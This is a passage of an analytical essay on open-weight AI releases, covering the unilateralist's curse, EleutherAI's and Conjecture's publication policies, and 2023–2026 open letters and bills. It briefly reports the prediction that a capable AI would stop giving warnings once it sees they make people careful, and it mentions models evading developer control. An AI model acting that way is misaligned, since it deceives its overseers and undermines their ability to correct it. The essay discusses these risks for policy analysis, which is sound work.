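Successful defences are less visible than attacks, because when a company repairs a flaw before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to report. Defenders have found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview alone, but nobody knows how many of them would have been exploited by criminals. A list of incidents therefore makes AI look worse for security than it is, even if every entry is accurate.

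The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from how little damage the Hugging Face agents did. He compares this to feeling the first light rain of a hurricane and deciding that the storm isn't so bad. The comparison assumes that the danger will grow, which optimists dispute, but the evidence is weak even if the danger stays constant. A run of 1,000 incidents like the July breach without a disaster would still be compatible with a 0.3% chance of disaster in each one, since 0.997^1000 is about 5%. At that rate, the next 1,000 incidents would have about a 95% chance of including at least one disaster.

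Hanania thinks the dangers of new technologies usually appear early, as they did with cars and aeroplanes, which gives people a chance to fix them. OpenAI tightened its security after the July breach, which supports his view to that extent. Alexander expects such warnings to stop once an AI is clever enough to see that they make people more careful. No incident involving today's models can test that prediction.

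Even for ordinary hacking, the evidence soon went out of date. On 1 December, a week after reporting that attackers were using nothing new, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC now advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours.

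## Who decides on a release when estimates of harm differ

The evidence on open weights changes so quickly that developers have to decide whether to publish a model while they still disagree about the danger. Each can publish its model without asking the others, and nobody can recall the copies. The most optimistic developer may therefore decide for everyone, even if all the others with equally good models have held back.

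### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises when any one of several people can do something that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement of whether it would do good. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, and in 1859 a grazier called Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

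Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would do more harm than good, and that ten developers could each publish one. They judge the question independently, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that publishing is a good idea. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so there is a 40% chance that somebody publishes. For n developers who each have a probability p of making this mistake, the chance is

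1 − (1 − p)^n.

With 50 developers it rises to 92%, although no individual developer has become more careless.

Bostrom and colleagues derive p from a simple model in which each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error, and people act if their estimate is above zero. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, each person has a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one person acts is then 50% with four people and 82% with ten. If the harm is twice as large, the chance with ten people falls to 21%. So the curse is weaker when the harm is large compared with people's errors in estimating it. This offers little reassurance about AI, because careful people's estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold, so at least some of them must be very wrong.

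Nobody in this model is selfish, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The average of the ten would probably be close to the truth. But if any one person can take the action, whether it happens depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of ten is usually too high. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) starts from the same problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

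Letting many people veto a release is not automatically the safe choice, because the chance of a mistaken veto also grows with the number of people who can cast one. If a release would do good, but any of ten reviewers can veto it and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 40% chance that the public never gets the model. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. If each had a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good resolution on AI, the resolution would fail 67% of the time.

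### Remedies for random error

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, just enough to cancel out the unilateralist's curse. Sharing evidence and talking is the obvious first step, but a developer may be unable to prove that a model is dangerous without revealing how to do something dangerous with it. People also often still disagree after a long discussion, as the sceptics and the concerned group did in the eight-week study of 2023.

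People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else who could take it had decided not to. A sensible bidder at an auction similarly offers less than the item seems to be worth. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the only person able to act should do so whenever their estimate is above zero. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, only if it is above 1. An estimate of 0.8 would therefore justify a release by the only developer able to make it, but not by one of four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the curse is not inherent to all agents.

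This correction depends on knowing how many others could publish and why they haven't. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their closed models, so they have a reason to keep the weights private even if publishing them would be harmless. A developer that is alone in wanting to publish therefore has weaker evidence of danger than the correction assumes.

A simpler remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would cut the chance of a harmful release in the ten-developer example from 40% to 5%, because only one person's mistake would matter. A majority vote would cut it to about three in a million, because at least six developers, each with an independent 5% chance of error, would have to be wrong at once. People who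 can't hold a vote can try to imagine how it would go.

Scientists have done something like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

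One objection is that humanity owes a lot to people who acted alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and remarks that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm so far. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that in the past the curse may have offset too much deference to authority. They doubt that modern science is too deferential, because it rewards people for being original and first. AI companies have at least as much to gain from being first, so excessive deference is probably not what holds back releases of AI models.

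### Why the remedies fail between the two camps

Voting works because random errors tend to cancel out. Suppose instead that the ten developers all judge risk by the same method, which has a 20% chance of making a harmful release look good to all of them. A vote on a harmful release would then go wrong 20% of the time, and adding voters who use the same method wouldn't help. Bostrom and colleagues say that voting reduces bias only if people's biases are at least partly independent. Optimists share many assumptions with one another, as do alignment researchers, so the result would mostly depend on how many people from each camp voted.

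The result would then depend on who gets a vote. If six of the ten developers favour publishing and four oppose it, the vote is 6–4 in favour. But if votes also go to three other groups that could have built such a model and refused because they thought it dangerous, the result is 7–6 against. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem but don't settle it. They also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which for a powerful AI model could mean most of the world. Another option they consider is excluding anyone who intends to go ahead whatever the result.

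National laws can bind developers in one country, but if laws differ, the most permissive country decides for the rest whether a model is released. Hedlin objected to an American ban on open models for this reason.

Deferring to other people's beliefs is no easier. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they start from the same assumptions, know each other's estimates, and know that the others are rational. The two camps start from different assumptions about how often the world changes radically, so his result doesn't apply to them. Each camp can also explain why the other is wrong. Optimists suspect alignment researchers of being attached to speculative arguments, or of marketing, while the optimists' critics point to the money that companies make from open models. People who think an estimate is biased will correct for the bias rather than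 average the estimate with their own. This may be why most sceptics in the 2023 study said that a change of mind among prominent alignment researchers wouldn't affect their own estimates.

Someone who wanted to split the difference would still have to choose a method, and the idea of deference doesn't determine which one. The final medians in that study were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but their geometric mean, which treats a tenfold difference as equally large at any level, is about 1.5%.

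Still, people who follow only their inside view lose any correction the other camp could have given them, and the curse then has its full effect. The effects are uneven because an optimistic developer can publish weights without anyone's agreement, while an alignment researcher who disagrees usually cannot stop the release. A pessimistic government can block a release within its own borders, and it could be wrong too.

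### A student's copy of GPT-2

Connor Leahy is one of the few people known to have given up a release out of deference to others. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because it feared malicious use, and described the smaller release as an experiment in responsible disclosure. Leahy, then an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this kind of model, decided to rebuild the full version, which had 1.5 billion weights. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600–800, plus a great deal of free computing power from Google.

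He announced that he would publish the weights on 1 July 2019 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He explained his reasons in an essay of about 11,000 words and asked people to argue with him. According to *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a LessWrong post that quotes him at length, OpenAI's staff talked to him for an hour and told him about dangers he had not considered, but he still meant to publish. The post attributes his change of mind to Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shlegeris argued that, whatever the risk from GPT-2, someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns, even mistaken ones.

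Leahy wrote that he still stood by most of what he had said. He had changed his decision much more than his opinion of GPT-2, which is almost exactly what it means to "comply in action, defy in thought". But he gave up little by deferring, because his copy turned out to be weaker than the small version OpenAI had already published. One reader called his decision purely symbolic and suspected that he had enjoyed the attention of important people. The post's author thought this unfair, since Leahy had held out after talking to OpenAI, the most prestigious party to approach him.

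Leahy's restraint also didn't keep a large GPT-2 from the public for long. Two master's students with no experience of language models built and published their own copy. *OpenGPT-2* justifies the release on the grounds that many other people could do the same and that such models were useful for detecting machine-written text. The first reason is the argument from inevitability again, which lets every developer conclude that its own release adds nothing. OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, so even if Leahy's copy had been as good as the original, publishing it in July would have given people the full model only about four months early. OpenAI's publication was the last step of a staged release, which it intended as a test case for later developers. Z.ai followed a similar idea when it delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in 2026.

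### EleutherAI and GPT-3

In July 2020, a year after deciding not to publish, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as a group on the chat platform Discord that wanted to build a public equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had described in a paper without releasing the weights. The paper *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes most early members as software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields who didn't want the dangers of such models hidden from the public. Volunteers did nearly everything in public. They released GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, each the largest public English model of its type at the time.

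EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributes to Leahy, calls AI safety one of the most important problems to work on, if not the most important. It gives three main reasons for releasing a model anyway.

One reason EleutherAI gave for releasing a large model was that safety researchers without much money needed such models to study before they became dangerous. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that another model of that size wouldn't either. It also argued that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, because the paper showed that building such a model was simple if one had the money. It expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to do more than 99% of the harm, and to be able to get the technology anyway. It also thought that hiding language models wouldn't protect society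 from disinformation, which troll farms already produced cheaply. Leahy had said much the same in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, arguing that the trend would not be "meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not".

The figure of 99% was a guess, but later estimates give it some support. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that if OpenAI had published its training code, Meta would have finished its own model of GPT-3's size only two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B two months sooner. By these estimates, withholding the code hardly slowed a rich company. It slowed EleutherAI's volunteers more, but a lack of money and expertise slowed them much more than the missing code did. GPT-NeoX-20B came out 21 months after the GPT-3 paper and had only about a ninth as many weights as GPT-3.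 EleutherAI had argued that if volunteers could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could, but its volunteers never built one that large.

The argument about dangerous actors also depends on the worst of them being rich or skilled enough to train their own models. That may be true of governments, but the British cyber agency's report of November 2026 describes attackers using cheap open models that somebody else had trained. EleutherAI's decision was probably right for the models of 2021, because GPT-J was far too weak to be much use to a hacker, but the same reasoning doesn't apply well to models that can break into networks.

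EleutherAI said it would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, because nobody could know what such a model might do. GLM-5.2 has less than a thousandth of a quadrillion weights, and it can already carry out parts of an attack on a company's network. Size turned out to be a poor warning sign, or at least EleutherAI's limit was far too high to be useful.

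### From open research to secrecy

By 2022 many of EleutherAI's leaders cared more about alignment than about building models. Phang and colleagues wrote that the group had focused on AI risk from the start, but EleutherAI later wrote that alignment was not the main focus at first, though many core members thought it important. All three founders eventually left to do alignment research full-time at OpenAI or at Conjecture, a company Leahy co-founded in 2022.

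Conjecture took almost the opposite approach to publishing. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which the company thought was not many years away. The policy divides projects into secret, private and public. Staff may discuss a secret project only with the people on a written list, and any project that could conceivably make AI more capable should start as secret. Anyone who deliberately leaks such information, including a senior leader, loses their job.

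The policy justifies this with the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. One careless employee is enough to let a secret out, just as one optimistic developer is enough to publish a model. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99^30, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%, and at 90% it is 4%.

Before Conjecture makes a private project public, everyone working on it has to agree, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders. This protects against a single overconfident researcher, but it also means that one mistaken objection can block a harmless result. If ten people work on a project and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, Conjecture would withhold 40% of its harmless results. The outsiders it was considering in 2022, among them Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, were all alignment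 researchers. They could catch a colleague's random mistake, but they would be less likely to notice a mistake common among alignment researchers.

Some critics found it hard to trust the policy because Leahy had gone from one extreme to the other without much new evidence or public explanation. They thought he might change his mind again, and Conjecture's leaders could rewrite the rules whenever they liked. The nondisclosure agreements the company asked its staff to sign don't prevent this, since they bind only the staff. Others replied that attacking people for changing their minds discourages everyone from doing so. This seems a fair defense of Leahy's character, but outsiders who rely on a company's promise still need to know how easily the company can break it.

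The change was also smaller than it looks. EleutherAI never promised to publish everything, and Phang and colleagues have a passage headed "Not Everything Should Be Public". EleutherAI's models imitated something that richer organisations already had, whereas Conjecture's policy is mainly about new discoveries. A person could consistently support publishing what others can already do while keeping new capabilities secret. Conjecture even wants to hide its interest in techniques that other researchers have already published, because attention makes people more likely to use them. That follows from Leahy's earlier belief that most of the damage from GPT-3 came from showing that it was possible.

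### The people who stayed

After EleutherAI's founders left, the remaining members stated that minimising existential risk was one of the group's aims and that it would not take on projects it expected to increase that risk overall. The group became a nonprofit institute in early 2023. It now describes AI as "both highly promising and potentially dangerous", but insists that the employees of a few companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide AI's future. It signed a 2026 open letter in support of open weights and also works on safeguards that survive retraining, as in *Deep Ignorance*.

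EleutherAI's researchers have disagreed about the size of the danger. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of extinction at about 1% when Belrose led the institute's work on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Stella Biderman, its executive director, sounds much more worried. In written evidence to US senators, Biderman described a reason for access that doesn't depend on AI being safe. She wrote that the founders thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 was holding back research on what such models could do, their limits and their biases.

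She went further in August 2026, when she said on a podcast that nobody should be building frontier models at all (*Stella Biderman on The Information Bottleneck*, 2026). Her condition was that the goal is to make the world as safe as possible, and she evidently has other goals, since she also spoke of wanting to live in a democratic society. She had been surprised by how fast AI was improving, although she had long expected faster progress than most people did. She thought the way to make the world safer was to make AI less agentic, meaning less inclined to pursue goals on its own.

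Biderman saw no reason to think that widespread access to AI would help hackers more than defenders in the long run, and she said that giving defenders access makes the world safer on average. The rise in attacks during the following months doesn't refute this, because attackers may gain first while defenders are still repairing old software, but it does show that the words "in the long run" matter. Her position is close to that of danielms, who wants frontier development to stop and open models to remain.

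### Same models, different conclusions

EleutherAI's history suggests that people who train and study the same models can still disagree about the risk. Leahy helped build GPT-NeoX-20B and went on to run a company that kept its work secret by default. The encyclopedia article *Connor Leahy* now lists him as an advocate on AI risk. Belrose also studied language models there and put the risk at 1%. Biderman stayed, kept publishing models, and came to think that work on frontier models was unsafe.

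The models Leahy and Belrose shared may have been the wrong evidence for settling their disagreement, which is about systems far more capable than GPT-NeoX-20B. That model would have behaved in much the same way whichever of them was right. Studying it further could teach them a lot about how networks represent facts without bringing their estimates of extinction risk any closer together. The evidence did help with the more modest question of what would follow from releasing EleutherAI's models. Researchers used them for interpretability work, as the founders had hoped, and no catastrophe followed.

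EleutherAI is only one organisation, and the selection bias that affects surveys applies here too, because those most worried about publishing had the strongest reason to leave. The founders' departure also doesn't show that experience with large models makes people more afraid, because the founders took alignment seriously before they trained any.

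## Open letters and legislation, 2023 to 2026

People who disagree about a risk can still support the same measure for different reasons. For example, someone who fears extinction and someone who fears monopoly might both want AI companies to report accidents. Since 2023, open letters and bills that required little of their supporters have drawn people from both camps, while attempts to restrict what developers may train or publish have mostly divided the camps.

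### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they didn't. According to the text reproduced by Longterm Wiki, the letter's guiding principle is that people should develop powerful AI systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive". This puts the burden of proof on developers, which someone who thinks the risk is near zero has little reason to accept. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk. LeCun and Ng publicly opposed the pause. No leading laboratory announced one, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

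In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Someone who put the risk at 1% could sign as easily as someone who put it at 50%, and because the statement named no policy, signing it didn't oblige anyone to change anything.

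Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October 2023, just before the first international summit on AI safety. LeCun was among the signatories. The signatories accepted that people can abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. They wanted governments to support independent research and make it easier for new companies to compete. The statement does not contradict the sentence about extinction, which concerns how serious the danger is, not who should have access to models.

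The Future of Life Institute returned in 2025 with a stronger demand, a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it. Over 50,000 people endorsed the ban, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The campaign showed that a call for a ban could attract a broad group of people, but no ban resulted.

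### California's SB 1047

Unlike an open letter, a bill has to specify who must do what. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

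The bill extended a developer's duties to versions of its model that other people had modified, which was a problem for developers who release their weights. Early drafts also required developers to be able to shut a model down, and critics feared that this included every copy. A company that has published its weights can't shut down every copy or stop people from removing the safeguards, so keeping the weights private might be the only way to be sure of meeting these duties. Jeremy Howard, LeCun and Ng all opposed the bill.

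Wiener amended the bill to meet some of these objections. He limited the shutdown requirement to copies that the developer controlled. Anyone who spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to retrain a covered model would become responsible for the result as its developer. The original company would therefore not be liable for a model that a rich organisation had rebuilt, but it could still be held responsible if someone spent $50,000 on removing the safeguards, which is the more common case and the one that worries critics of open weights most.

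The amendments also replaced a proposed regulatory agency with a smaller board and limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. They persuaded Anthropic, which said in August that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the open-source opponents still objected, as did Meta, Google and OpenAI. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, some of them against their employer's position.

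The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable criticism of the threshold, and it also applied to EleutherAI's promise to withhold a model with a quadrillion weights.

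A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, also by Wiener. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), it requires prominent AI companies to publish how they follow good safety practice, gives them a channel for reporting severe incidents to the state, protects whistleblowers, and allows fines. SB 53 kept SB 1047's idea of a written safety plan, which open-weight developers can comply with, but dropped the provisions they could not: the shutdown requirement, the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and the responsibility for other people's modifications.

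New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks. This agreement is only about disclosure, so a company can honestly report that a model is dangerous and still release it.

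### Reports of a ban on Chinese models

In mid-July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the best American models. On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might ban cutting-edge Chinese models. In 2025, some officials had already considered a trade blacklist, an official warning about Chinese laboratories, and an order making American companies liable for breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped all three, but some of those colleagues had since left.

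The New York Times later reported that the White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had spent weeks debating what to do. Their options included sanctions and barring American cloud companies from doing business with the Chinese developers, according to The Decoder's summary, *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

The officials complained that criminals could use the models for cyberattacks and that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. A ban on use by American companies might punish Moonshot for distillation by taking away customers, but it would do little to stop hackers, who could still download the weights. Amodei made this point a week later.

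None of this was a proposal to stop publication in general. By 24 July the administration seemed to want to preserve open AI development while taking a hard line on China, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But American businesses had come to rely on cheap Chinese models, and many companies thought the threat was aimed at open weights themselves.

### Three texts in five days

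*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* came out on 24 July with 25 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By 3 August it had more than 270, including EleutherAI, Amazon and Interconnects AI, which shares its name with Nathan Lambert's newsletter. The signatories asked the government to help startups and researchers pay for computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks".

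Anthropic did not sign. On 27 July Amodei replied that his company had never advocated a ban. He proposed instead to stop China from getting powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and make safety testing compulsory for all sufficiently capable models. He also disputed the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

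*Pacing the Frontier* followed on 28 July. By early August, 1,324 individual employees of AI companies had signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for slowing frontier development if necessary, but they did not ask anyone to slow down.

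| | Open-weights letter | Amodei's statement | *Pacing the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on open weights | Opposed | Opposed | Not mentioned |
| Testing | Favours evaluation, without a duty to test before release | Compulsory before release, for open and closed models | Mentions existing work to monitor releases |
| Distillation | A legitimate technique, with targeted rules against unlawful copying | Targeted measures against copying on an industrial scale | Not mentioned |
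| Chips for China | Not mentioned | Stop sales and smuggling | Not mentioned |
| Slowing development | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Prepare the means to do it |

Despite their argument, Amodei and the companies both opposed a general ban and wanted targeted rules against unlawful copying, though they would probably have disagreed about which copying is unlawful. A bipartisan bill announced on 23 July would address some of this copying by letting AI companies share information about foreign distillation attacks (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026).

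The companies and Amodei disagreed most clearly about what should happen before there is evidence of harm. The companies wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Amodei wanted to test for harms that nobody had yet demonstrated, such as help with making a pandemic virus. Waiting for a demonstration does little damage and avoids needless rules if the harm is small and repairable, but with a pandemic it would mean waiting until the catastrophe had happened.

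Open weights also conflict with pacing, though less obviously. If closed laboratories stopped improving their models for a year while open developers six months behind them continued at their usual speed, the open models would catch up after six months and be six months ahead by the end of the year. Open developers might slow down without better models to distil, but any lasting agreement would still have to include the leading ones, several of which are Chinese. OpenAI seems to have recognised this, since its endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* mentions working with other laboratories and "the open-source community".

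### Who backed more than one

OpenAI backed both the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier* as a company. Google and Meta signed the open-weights letter, and senior staff at both companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Amodei also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and Anthropic endorsed it. EleutherAI signed the open-weights letter, while its co-founder Leo Gao, now at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* and wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

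These combinations are consistent because the two texts ask for different things. This difference also explains why the request about pacing was easier to support than the six-month pause of 2023. Suppose a well-timed slowdown would prevent a loss of 1,000, while preparing for one would cause a loss of 1 and slowing down immediately would cause a loss of 50. Preparing is then worthwhile for anyone who sees more than a 0.1% chance that a slowdown will be needed and will work, but slowing down immediately makes sense only above 5%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% would therefore sign the 2026 statement and reject the 2023 letter, while someone who puts it at 20% could sign both.

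In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the drafters chose this approach deliberately, so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. Nate Soares considered the result too soft. He complained that the opening statement, that a good future "is not guaranteed", hides a disagreement between experts who put the chance of destroying civilisation at 2–20% and others who put it above 90%. He said that if engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the sentence was weak but thought a blunter one would have lost signatures.

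People also disagree more about the downsides of preparing than the example suggests. Some opponents think that tools for slowing AI everywhere would lead to international tyranny, so they consider it dangerous even to prepare such tools. Someone who shares that fear and thinks the risk from AI is near zero would have no reason to sign.

The signatures also do not show what most employees think. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when 533 of its 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed. Some of the others will not have seen the statement, or may have been afraid to sign. The number of chief scientists on the list is more impressive than the total.

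The statement also addresses a different problem from the unilateralist's curse, in which one willing developer is enough to publish a model. A slowdown needs every leading developer to take part. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. The companies therefore want a neutral party to check that everyone follows the same rules. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down.

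### Who profits from which rule

Both sides have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, and a free model of similar quality limits what they can charge for their closed ones. David Sacks accused "the leading closed labs" of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that these labs or their allies proposed banning open models every three to five months. The New York Times also reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The newspaper is suing OpenAI, so its report calls for some caution, but it cited more than half a dozen officials and people in the industry.

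Sellers of chips and other hardware, such as Nvidia, have the opposite interest, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* explains. So do Microsoft and Amazon, which rent businesses the computers to run downloaded models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power, and secondarily about security.

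Anthropic's refusal to sign fits both its stated beliefs and its business interests, so it is poor evidence of which one motivated the decision. The same is true of Nvidia's support. Positions that go against a company's interests are better evidence of what it believes, and companies on each side have taken a few.

OpenAI and Google earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, yet they signed the open-weights letter. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also told Fortune on 23 July that he did not support a ban on Chinese models. In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Fortune asks whether such statements are genuine, and the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish weights. OpenAI and Google's opposition to SB 1047 is better evidence against the simple claim that closed laboratories use regulation to crush free rivals, because the bill's rules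 would have been hardest on open-weight developers. Still, the two companies may just have disliked the burden on themselves more than they valued the burden on others.

Amodei admits that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, and says this has never been his goal. His alternatives could also help Anthropic. Limits on chips and distillation would weaken its Chinese competitors, and Nvidia would lose sales. Compulsory testing could favour closed models, depending on what counts as a safeguard. If an open model and a closed model are equally good at hacking, and the tester gives credit for monitoring users, the closed model may pass while the open one fails. That result could be justified, because monitoring reduces misuse, but it would still help Anthropic.

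The most damaging evidence about Anthropic came in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than under existing law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Because safety and commercial interest conflicted here, the episode suggests that commercial interest influences what the company asks for. It doesn't show that Amodei's worries about biology are insincere, let alone wrong.

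### What Washington did next

The companies that wanted open weights to remain unrestricted got most of what they asked for. After the outcry, the administration backed away from sanctions and turned to making American models more competitive. In early August it announced a framework for voluntary cooperation with AI developers. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework left out open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works for a lobbying firm, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", since it relied on developers' cooperation.

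The request for tools to slow development took longer to have an effect. Rep. Whitesides's office describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*. The bill would have CAISI, the government's testing centre, track how well AI systems can develop their successors. In September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws called for coordinated pacing and cited the recent hacking by AI agents as a warning (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026).

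By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, but none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow, which goes further than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*. Most of its rules would not take effect for 18 months.

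Requiring approval before release would affect open-weight models more than closed ones. Nobody can recall published weights, so a cautious regulator would set a higher bar for open-weight models even if the law treated both kinds alike.

The third bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), deals with open weights explicitly. Its 22 July text lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification, a change in a model's deployment that calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that sold access to a model and later decided to publish it would have to assess the risk again. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers both misuse and a model evading its developer's control, which is the alignment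 researchers' main fear.

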